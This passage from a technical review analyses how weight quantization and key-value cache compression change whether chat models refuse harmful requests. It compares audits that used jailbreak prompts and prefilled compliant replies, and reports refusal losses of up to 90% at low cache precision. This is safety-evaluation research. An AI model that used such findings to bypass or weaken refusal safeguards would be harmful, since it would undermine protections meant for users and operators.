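The choice of measure also affects which copies count as dangerous. The five AWQ and GPTQ copies in the table lost more than 20 points on both measures. The three GGUF copies lost 4 to 8 points according to the judge, so none of them would meet the 10-point criterion. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that all ten flagged copies kept their classification, which is hard to reconcile with the judged rates in the table unless the classification still used the keyword counts.

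### A screen based on how refusals open

Testing every quantized copy for safety takes time, so Kadadekar looked for a quicker way to spot copies that might be unsafe. Many chat models begin most of their refusals with the same few words. In the copies that lost the most refusals, the remaining ones tended to open in more varied ways and run longer.

Kadadekar's index combines four features of a copy's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share with an opening that no other refusal has, the overall variety of openings, and the average length. For each feature $i$, let $\phi_i$ be the size of the change from the original, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The score is

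$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, \phi_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index marked 23 of the 45 copies as low risk and selected the other 22 for direct testing, including all ten that Kadadekar had flagged. The share of unique openings alone would have identified nine of them. Kadadekar also recalculated the index's weights 45 times, leaving out one copy each time, and the index still identified all ten. But the features and the cutoff were chosen using the same 45 copies, so this is weak evidence of how well the index would work on new models. Even without this problem, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as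 low as 72%.

This result is also partly circular. If a copy only rewords its refusals, the keyword search will count fewer of them, and the index will rise because the openings have changed. The index could then appear to predict a loss of refusals when both numbers reflect new wording. Testing the index against human labels would avoid this problem.

Measurements from inside the models did worse than the index. One used the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates refusing from complying. In every copy that Kadadekar examined, even those that had lost many refusals, this direction was almost the same as in the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. So a model can keep the internal distinction and still refuse less often.

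### Whether other audits find the same direction

Mixed results go back at least to *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024). *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that compression can make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

Kharinaev and colleagues ran a larger audit in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025). They made 66 quantized variants of four models, wrote 1,067 difficult questions, and had people label 4,268 of the answers. No method was consistently the safest, and the ranking depended heavily on the model. In an earlier version of the paper, a 4-bit method called QUIK did best on Llama-3.1-8B and worst on Mistral-7B, while AWQ did best on Mistral and clearly reduced safety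 on Llama. Safety fell further at 2 bits, especially for Llama.

Their tests also show that a safety benchmark can easily miss a change in refusal. On a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, the 4-bit copies scored slightly better than the originals on average. But the same test could not distinguish the ordinary Llama from a version deliberately altered to stop refusing.

Prasad and Pal's study is the best evidence against a general loss of refusal at 4 bits. They tested nine models from six families as 16-bit originals, 8-bit GPTQ copies and 4-bit AWQ copies. They also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly the software picks each token, from 0 (always the most probable token) to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often on the 4-bit copy than on the original. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, the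 weakest model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. If each 4-bit copy were equally likely to become safer or less safe, at least seven of the nine would show no increase about 9% of the time, so the result does not establish a trend towards safety. But it would be very surprising if 4-bit AWQ usually weakened refusal as much as it did in Kadadekar's audit.

In the same study, temperature affected the consistency of models' decisions more than the average success rate of attacks. At a temperature of 1, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53% in vulnerable models, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. Combining quantization with a higher temperature did not generally do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

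A compressed model can have a lower attack success rate without refusing more often. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested compressed reasoning models, two of them with 32 billion weights, against jailbreaks. Where these models seemed safer, it was mostly because their attempts to comply didn't produce a usable answer. Some of the apparent safety gains in other audits could have the same cause.

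Different 4-bit methods can also affect the same model differently. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared NF4, whose 16 levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are, with a method that spaces its levels evenly. NF4 increased the share of replies that a safety classifier flagged as harmful by 2.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.6), while even spacing produced no detectable change (+0.2 points). Over-refusal in English fell from 9.6% to 7.6% with NF4 and to 8.4% with even spacing, so the NF4 copy may simply have become a little more willing to answer everything. Kadadekar's audit can't show whether something similar happened there, because its safety tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

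*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that compression systematically weakens refusal. It illustrates this with a request that a 16-bit model declined and its NF4 copy answered in full. Such examples are easy to find whenever quantization changes which requests a model refuses, even if the overall refusal rate stays the same, and a search would probably also find requests that only the copy declined. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, published in Tech Policy Press, found that quantized models still refused harmful requests and did not start refusing harmless ones.

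### Whether faulty copies, small models or judges explain the losses

Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies differed from their originals in the program that ran them as well as in rounding. According to the technical report, the originals and the GGUF copies ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Transformers. Chat models expect markers around each message, and two programs may insert them differently or add different instructions. An earlier summary from the same project, Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), lists "backend-driven template divergence", or differences in this formatting between programs, among its subjects.

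The quality scores give another reason to suspect the software. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B gained 27 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording a reply shares. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a GPTQ copy of the same model lost three quarters of its mathematics score. Banterhearts attributes the gain to longer replies from a copy that had stopped refusing harmful requests, but the ROUGE-L prompts were ordinary tasks such as summarisation and coding, so answers to harmful requests could not have raised the score. A change in prompt format could plausibly affect both quality and refusal. The most common opening of phi-2's replies changed from "I'm sorry, but as" to "Answer: 1. Research and identify", which could also be a sign of a different prompt format.

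The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B both ran in Transformers, but the judge found that one refused 75.5% of the time and the other 62.3%, so at least that difference must come from quantization rather than software. The difference may reflect general damage to the model, since both copies lost about 13 points of quality and neither counted as a hidden danger. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers with the same prompts would show how much of the loss in the other models is due to rounding.

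Kaya's copies did run in the same software as their originals. On jailbreak prompts, neither the AWQ nor the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied significantly more often than the original, whereas the refusal rates of Kadadekar's copies of that model fell by more than 20 points. The two studies used different prompts, and Kaya's copies had groups of 64 weights instead of 128, so this is not a failed replication. But an operator cannot predict the effect on refusal from the name of the method alone.

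Some quantized copies are plainly faulty. When Kaya used GPTQ on Qwen2.5-3B, the copy's perplexity on the original's replies was more than 11,000 times higher, and Kaya excluded it. Any quality check would catch a fault like that. Errors in prompt formatting are harder to notice because the model still writes fluently. The developer of a tool on PyPI, an index of Python software, surveyed the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 185 that allowed a comparison with the original model, 26 produced a different prompt from the same conversation. An auditor testing such a copy could blame quantization for a change caused by the formatting. Users would experience the change either way, so it makes sense to test the exact file and software they will use.

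Small size explains part of the pattern. The largest losses Kadadekar measured were in models with 1 to 3 billion weights, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the two 7B models lost 12 to 19 points by keyword count. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested refusal in GGUF copies by writing the beginning of a compliant reply for the model to continue. According to Kaya's summary, the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. But small models don't always lose refusals at low precision. The Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which uses less than one bit per weight more than AWQ, refused 99.5% of the time by the judge's count.

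Errors by automatic judges are a less likely explanation for the largest losses. Banterhearts did change judges partway through. Its technical report indicates that one model labelled the replies of the two Llama originals and another labelled those of their AWQ and GPTQ copies, so part of the judged fall could come from the switch. But the keyword search also found large losses in these copies, and they remained on the list after Claude's relabelling. Kharinaev and colleagues found high agreement between human labels and an automatic judge in their own study. The evidence is weaker for the five of the ten flagged copies with losses of 11 to 16 points, because Banterhearts estimates that the audit could reliably detect only losses of at least 18.3 points.

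### What recurs across audits, and what would settle the rest

Q4_K_M has the most consistent safety record. Kadadekar found judge-scored changes of at most 2.7 points across six models, and Kaya found no significant shift in the two models tested in that format. At 2 bits, several audits found greater losses of safety, though the size of the loss varied by model and measure. No method was safe or unsafe for every model. AWQ was the best 4-bit method for one model in the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues, did little harm to most of the models Prasad and Pal tested, and had some of the worst results in Kadadekar's audit. Findings also conflict on whether training a model with rounding in place helps. Chen and colleagues found that it damaged safety less than rounding afterwards, while Kharinaev and colleagues found some of these training methods less safe.

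A larger study would need models well above 7 billion weights, where evidence on refusal is thin. It would run each copy and its original in the same program with identical tokens, and include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. People would need to read at least the replies on which the two versions differ. With paired prompts, the number required to detect a shift $\delta$ when churn is $c$ is roughly

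$$N \approx \frac{7.84\,c}{\delta^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. If 18% of prompts change label, detecting a shift of 3 percentage points takes about 1,600 prompts, several times as many as Kadadekar used to measure refusal.

Testing with more prompts would only measure refusal in one quantized copy more precisely. To find out whether a quantization method tends to weaken refusal, researchers would have to use it to make many copies of each model, with different sample texts and group sizes. If the copies' shifts in refusal typically varied by 5 points around their average, 25 copies would be enough to estimate that average to within about 2 points.

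## Whether the shifts exceed noise, and what determines their direction

Noise could explain some of the disagreement between audits, because a chat model's replies vary even when its weights stay the same. Before attributing a change to quantization, researchers have to know how much replies vary without it. They also have to explain why one quantized copy becomes more compliant and another less.

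### Answers that change while averages stay flat

Dutta and colleagues quantized chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights in six ways and counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy mostly stayed within 1% of the original model's, but every method except an 8-bit version of GPTQ flipped a substantial share of answers, often 5% or more.

Rounding turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a right answer on a four-option test can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so rounding changes their wrong answers more easily. For example, if rounding turns 5% of 600 right answers wrong and 7.5% of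 400 wrong answers right, 60 of the 1,000 answers change but accuracy stays the same.

The researchers also produced this pattern without quantization, by adding a little random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.4% to 49.0%, but 8.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, made five quantized copies of each of ten chat models and compared the copies' responses with the originals' on 13 sets of questions about social groups. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses changed from biased to unbiased or from unbiased to biased. When the score did change significantly, it was about as likely to fall as to rise.

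The 21% comes from five-turn conversations in which a classifier judged only the last reply. A small difference in an early reply can grow over later turns, so this is probably a harder test than a single question. On two multiple-choice sets, 13% to 14% of responses changed. The classifier overcounted changes on two other sets of free-form replies, so the figures for those sets are upper limits.

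Uncertain responses changed most. For a question with $K$ options, Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With two options, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47. Responses with an entropy above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time. On most question sets, fewer than 2% of responses with an entropy below 0.33 changed. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its responses changed. An earlier version of the study, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, called this causal evidence. The current version is more cautious, because the extra training may have altered more than the model's certainty.

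The average can also stay flat while bias rises for some groups and falls for others. In one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, biased responses about men rose by 18.6%, and in one copy of Qwen2.5-14B, those about short people fell by 14.1%. These are the most extreme changes among many combinations of model, method and group, so chance probably accounts for part of their size.

### How much replies vary without quantization

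Hua and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their comparison doesn't show how much the originals would have varied in ordinary use. Kaya tested three small chat models and measured this variation in two of them, using prompts that included the opening of a compliant reply. With random sampling, the judge gave different labels to two runs of the unquantized Qwen2.5-3B on 15.1% of prompts, and to two runs of the unquantized Llama-3.2-3B on 18.9%. Labels differed about as often between a run of the original and a run of its 4-bit copy, at 18.1% for Qwen and 19.4% for Llama, and neither increase was statistically significant.

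Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling but not all variation. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the last digits of a sum. On a server, that order often depends on how many requests the chip is processing together, as Horace He explains in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The reply a user receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

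He asked Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were the same. That software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

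In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared this kind of variation directly with the effect of quantization. They used two of Cloudflare's decision models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, which pick an answer from a fixed list instead of writing text. They counted how many decisions on 2,400 questions changed when they restarted the server, switched software, changed the batch size, or quantized the model.

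| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B | Decisions changed, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server, same model | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Different software, 16-bit weights | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| 8-bit quantization, two formats | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit quantization, two formats | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Every 4-bit copy changed far more decisions than any other source of variation, while the lighter of the two 8-bit formats changed barely more than the worst restart. The other 8-bit format, FP8, was distinguishable from a restart of the 16-bit model, although Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted it would not be.

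Results varied most between restarts when the 4-bit copies were restarted. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit copy of the larger model three times, and any two runs differed from each other on 4 to 22 decisions. But the three runs differed from the original on 137, 139 and 137 decisions. Restarting changed which close decisions differed from the original but hardly affected how many did.

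Most of the changes again cancelled out in the accuracy score. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M copy of the 27B model changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six correct answers. The changes were less evenly balanced with a different 4-bit format, where 762 answers went from right to wrong and 560 from wrong to right.

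These figures should not serve as a noise level for chat models, because a decision model makes one choice, while a chat model makes one at every token, and each choice affects later ones. This is probably why the judged label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even with Kaya's 8-bit copies. Individual changes at 4 bits are therefore weak evidence about refusal, and Kaya looked for net shifts larger than those in the 8-bit copies.

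### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya studied Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two situations. To test whether a model abandons a harmful reply once it has begun, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had them continue it. Kaya also gave them 400 jailbreak prompts and let them write the reply from the start. The software always chose the most probable token, and Kaya fixed the main tests in advance.

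Because the original and the copy answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which they differ carry information about a shift. If there is no real shift, each of these prompts is equally likely to go either way, as in a series of coin tosses. With $a$ prompts changing towards compliance and $b$ away from it, a rough test is

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

and chance alone rarely gives a value beyond 2 in either direction. The 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed about 54 labels for a net of 4, so $z$ is only about 0.5.

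When the reply had already begun, the 4-bit copy of the same model changed 101 labels, 68 towards harmful content and 33 away from it ($z \approx 3.5$). The rate of harmful replies rose by 6.2 percentage points, from 18.0% to 24.2%. In the same situation, Llama-3.2-3B's rate did not change by the judge's labels, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Kaya also labelled 800 replies in random order without knowing which version wrote them. Based on these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift is +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. This estimate is much less precise than the judge's, so it confirms the direction of the shift better than its size. Kaya read all 101 pairs in which the judge had labelled the two replies differently, but these contribute only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. Most of the rest comes from a random sample of 25 pairs in which the judge had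 found neither reply harmful. That sample represents 393 prompts, so a single pair in it moves the estimate by 2.8 points.

On the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B was the model that changed, and it became less compliant. The original did what the prompt asked 45.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 34.8%, a shift of −10.3 points. The two differed on 67 prompts, and 54 of those differences were towards refusal ($z$ ≈ −5). With a second judge model, which labels replies as safe or unsafe, the drop was 7.2 points. The 8-bit copy did not differ significantly from the original.

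However, the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against the original's 9.5%. Its refusals separated harmful from harmless requests no better than the original's did. The measure of this separation, $d'$, is about 1.4 for both versions if every unfulfilled request counts as a refusal. The extra refusals were mostly of prompts that look like jailbreaks, and the copy refused XSTest's plainly worded harmless prompts about as often as the original did.

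A shift can easily look larger than it is. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was only 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Llama-3.2-3B's shift also shrank between the two sets, from −14.5 points to −10.3, but remained clear.

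Loss of general ability does not explain the two shifts. Kaya measured this loss by how well each copy predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability at 4 bits but had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, caused the most loss but no shift in Qwen2.5-3B's continued replies.

### Errors of the same size in other patterns

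Two explanations remain for the direction of the shifts. It might depend on the model, so that any disturbance of this size would make Llama-3.2-3B more cautious and Qwen2.5-3B less cautious. Or it might depend on the particular rounding error in each copy. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaya made models with the same amount of error in different patterns.

With $W$ for the original weights and $E$ for the rounding error, a family of models has the weights

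$$W + aE$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the original, and $a = 1$ gives the weights of the 4-bit copy, stored in 16 bits. Setting $a = -1$ reverses the sign of every error but keeps its size, so a weight that rounding lowered by 0.04 goes up by 0.04 instead. Kaya also tried half and twice the error.

In other models, Kaya kept the size of the error but destroyed its pattern. Kaya shuffled the real errors within each group of 64 weights in three of them, and replaced the errors in the other three with random numbers from a bell curve (Gaussian errors), scaled to keep the total error in each row of weights the same. The table shows the shift in compliance for each, in percentage points, with Qwen2.5-3B tested on replies already begun and Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts.

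| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, stored in 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Adding the real error in 16 bits reproduced both shifts, which rules out the 4-bit software's low-precision arithmetic as their cause. Reversing the error reversed both estimated shifts. Neither reversed shift is clearly different from zero by itself, but each clearly differs from the actual copy's shift. If any disturbance shifted a model the same way, the reversed error should have shifted it in the same direction as the real one.

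The shuffled and Gaussian errors test whether the size of the error alone matters. They caused an average shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero.

If compliance responds roughly linearly to small changes in the weights, halving the error should halve the shift. The results were close to this. On average, one full unit of error raised compliance by 4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.2 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Half the error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant but raised its perplexity on the original's replies by only about 0.5%, so a developer who checked only perplexity would probably have approved that model.

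Kaya concludes that the direction depends on the specific rounding error. This fits the data well, but it doesn't mean that rounding is worse than other errors of the same size. For Llama-3.2-3B, one shuffled error changed refusal by −7.3 points and one Gaussian error by +6.5, both clearly different from zero. So random errors can shift refusal too, and their average is near zero only because they shift it in different directions. The real error had a larger effect than all six random ones in both models, but a seventh random error would also be the most extreme of the seven, either highest or lowest, 29% of the time.

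Kaya ran the full set of comparisons only for the two combinations of model and situation that had already shown a shift, and this selection favours real errors with unusually large effects. The reported intervals account for which prompts were chosen but not which random errors were drawn, so they understate the uncertainty in the gap between real and random errors.

A lean could still explain part of Llama-3.2-3B's shift. If the response were linear, the reversed error would have given +10.3 points instead of +3.7. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift does not change sign with the error. The three shuffled errors all made the model less compliant, by 4.8 points on average, while the three Gaussian errors all made it more compliant. Shuffling keeps the large errors in the same groups of weights, while Gaussian errors spread them across a row, so it might matter which groups have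 the large errors. But even if the two kinds of error had the same effect, all three results of one kind would fall above all three of the other about 10% of the time.

Other quantization methods provide a further test because their rounding errors differ. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B's continued replies by +4.8 points, almost as much as plain rounding, but did not shift Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts. Q4_K_M shifted neither, though it still changed 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels. GPTQ and MXFP4 made Llama-3.2-3B less compliant, by 5.2 and 16.0 points. The MXFP4 result is hard to explain by a shared error pattern, because its errors are almost unrelated to those of plain rounding (cosine similarity 0.07). Either two unrelated errors happened to shift Llama-3.2-3B in the same direction, or the model tends to refuse more under some kinds of disturbance.

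Kaya's study has other limitations. All three models have only 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only replies whose opening words had been supplied to the models, so Llama-3.2-3B's main result depends on judge models. The main judge is itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen family. Most replies hit a limit of 128 tokens, but tripling that limit on a subset of prompts left both shifts in place.

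### Why some replies change and others do not

The margin that Dutta and colleagues used for benchmark answers works for refusal as well. Let $m$ be how strongly a model favours complying over refusing, so that it complies when $m$ is positive. Quantization changes this to $m + \varepsilon$, and the model's behaviour changes if the two have opposite signs. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies this idea to reward models, which score replies during post-training and so decide which of two is better. If $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of $\sigma$, the probability of a change is

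$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. A decision with a margin of one $\sigma$ changes 16% of the time, and one with a margin of two changes 2.3% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of the changed decisions had margins below two $\sigma$.

The formula was less accurate for some chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, including many with margins of three to five $\sigma$. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) reports a similar result for refusal. According to Kaya's summary, predictions based on random noise in the weights underestimated how often models changed whether they began a reply by refusing, although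 the refusals that broke were the weakest ones. Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to errors in the key-value cache, arguing that weak signals along the refusal directions leave small margins.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) give a different account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. They argue that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion instead of only adding noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that this predicted the share of changed decisions in 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinkage alone cannot change a choice between two options, because half of a positive margin is still positive. A more general linear rule is

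$$m' = c\,m + b$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. Here the offset $b$ does all the work: if it is positive, some refusals turn into compliance and nothing changes the other way. Since Kaya found changes in both directions in every model, there must also be some variation from prompt to prompt.

Small margins explain which answers are at risk better than they explain the direction of a shift. Suppose that near the border between refusing and complying, a share $f$ of prompts falls in each unit of margin. For small changes in the margin,

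$$\text{churn} \approx f\,\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|, \qquad \text{shift in compliance} \approx f\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. Say $f$ is 10%, and rounding raises the margin by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Then 10% of prompts change to complying and 5% to refusing, so churn is 15% and the shift is +5 points. If rounding raised and lowered margins equally, there would be churn but no shift.

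This matches what Kaya found. The same rounding error affects every prompt, so it can push many margins the same way, as it seems to have done in Llama-3.2-3B, where 54 of 67 changes went towards refusal. An error with a different pattern can change nearly as many responses without causing an overall shift, as with Q4_K_M. The margins could also cause a consistent shift if many more prompts lay just on one side of the border between refusing and complying than on the other. But random errors would then shift the model in a consistent direction too, and the shifts from Kaya's random errors averaged close to zero.

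Other studies also suggest that the method has less influence on which prompts are at risk than on the direction of the shift. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The sizes of two methods' errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Dutta and colleagues also found that several methods tended to change the answers to the same questions.

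A small margin only roughly predicts which answers will change. In the 9B model that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested, the 16.3% of questions answered with less than 70% confidence accounted for 86% to 90% of the changes at 4 bits. But most answers to those questions didn't change, and 11 changes occurred where the original model had been at least 90% confident. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.30 to −0.35 between the original model's margin and whether 4-bit rounding broke an answer. However, rounding broke only 1 to 4 of about 270 answers in that test, so there were few failures to predict.

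When quantization errors are much larger, general damage to the model matters more than the direction of a small shift. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested how well three models used software tools in Polish. Performance collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit GGUF formats in all three, though most of their other behaviour under quantization differed. One 7B model completed 50.7% of tasks at 4 bits, 46.3% at 3 bits and 14.9% at 2 bits. Kaya's roughly linear relation between error and refusal probably doesn't hold for errors this large.

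### Movement along the refusal direction

A measurement inside the model might predict a shift without thousands of test replies. Kadadekar had found that the refusal direction itself barely changes in quantized copies, even those that refuse much less. Kaya asked a different question, which is how far along that direction a model's internal state lies when it is about to reply. If $h$ is the state and $r$ is the original's refusal direction, the position is

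$$p = r \cdot h$$

and a higher value should go with more refusal.

In both models, $p$ appears to move in the direction that the model's behaviour would suggest. In Qwen2.5-3B, when the reply had already begun, the real rounding error lowered $p$ by 0.80 and the reversed error raised it by 0.13. Half the real error lowered $p$ by 0.36, and twice the real error lowered it by 2.16. In Llama-3.2-3B on jailbreak prompts, the real error raised $p$ by 0.13 and the reversed error lowered it by the same amount.

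But $p$ also shifted in copies whose behaviour did not change significantly. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 lowered $p$ by 0.61 and one of the Gaussian errors lowered it by 0.66, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. On jailbreak prompts, $p$ fell even further in the 4-bit copy, by 1.42, without a significant change in the refusal rate. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the rounding error caused the largest drop in compliance, even though it lowered $p$, which should have reduced refusal.

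Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the rank correlation between the change in $p$ and the change in compliance was −0.44, which could be chance. Across 14 versions of Llama-3.2-3B it was −0.54, just significant at the usual threshold. The refusal direction may well be part of how rounding changes behaviour, but a developer could not use this measurement to decide which versions to release. It is a single number taken at the start of a reply, so it does not capture how close each prompt was to the border between refusing and complying, or what happens in the tokens that follow.

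### What a larger replication would settle

The most useful addition to Kaya's design would be many more random errors. If rounding errors behave like random ones, then in a study with 39 random errors per model, the real error should be the most extreme of the 40 errors, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Such a study could test whether rounding errors differ from random ones, provided it included models that had shown no shift. Kaya's experiments took about 108 hours on a single Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a larger study is feasible for small models.

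If real rounding errors shift refusal no more than random errors do, a method's average record is little help in predicting how the next quantized copy will behave, so someone has to test each one. If real errors consistently push a model in one direction, something about rounding causes the bias, and a better method might remove it. Comparing more shuffled errors with more Gaussian ones would show whether Llama-3.2-3B's apparent bias is real and whether it depends on which weights have the large errors.

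It is also unclear how model size affects these shifts. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models typically changed fewer answers. On one set of questions, a 4-bit method changed 5.6% of answers in the 70B version of Llama-2 and about 1.6 times as many in the 7B version. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. Neither result shows how large the net shifts in refusal would be in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody has tried Kaya's matched errors on a model that large.

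## Compressing the key-value cache while a model runs

Compressing the key-value cache changes only the stored record of the current conversation. Unlike quantizing the weights, it leaves the model itself unchanged, so an operator can get the original behaviour back by turning compression off.

Some methods store every cache entry in fewer bits, while others discard entries or merge those of several tokens into one. Storing entries less precisely causes small errors throughout the cache, whereas discarding them can remove one instruction almost completely and leave the next one intact.

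### Refusals lost when the cache uses fewer bits

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Most came from AdvBench (520 harmful requests), HarmBench (320 more), XSTest and the instruction-following test IFEval, and the researchers wrote another 63. They rounded the keys and values to between 8 and 2 bits, with separate levels for each token, and set the models to always choose the most probable next token. A model called WildGuard classified which replies were refusals. Two people labelled 200 replies without knowing which version had written them, and WildGuard's labels matched their final labels on 94%.

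The table shows the share of refusals lost in some of the AdvBench tests, next to the overall refusal rate and the perplexity as a multiple of the original's.

| Model and cache | Refusals lost, % | Refusal rate, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2 | 63.1 → 61.9 | 1.03× |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 4 bits | 5.4 | 91.9 → 88.5 | 1.03× |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 20.1 | 91.9 → 74.6 | 1.26× |
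| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 1.7 | 93.1 → 96.3 | 4.8× |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 51.6 | 93.8 → 47.7 | 9.1× |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 0.8 | 99.0 → 98.3 | 1.5× |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 91.8 | 99.0 → 8.1 | 335× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 bits | 0.2 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 1.06× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3 | 99.0 → 10.0 | 6,900× |

No single precision below 8 bits was safe for every model. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits and lost nearly all of them at 2, while Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its refusals at 4. Larger models in the Qwen family kept more of their refusals, but even the 72-billion-weight model lost 98.4% of them at 2 bits, compared with 0.2% at 4.

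Xu and colleagues explain the sudden drops in terms of the margins of a model's refusals. If most refusals have similar margins, errors smaller than those margins change very few refusals, but many fail together once the errors reach that size.

Operators compress the cache mainly to handle long texts, but the loss of refusals did not grow with length in a smaller test that put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopaedia text before each request. Qwen2.5-7B lost at least 91% of its refusals at every length, and Mistral-7B's losses varied between 1.5% and 13.8% with no clear trend.

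### Silent losses and general collapse

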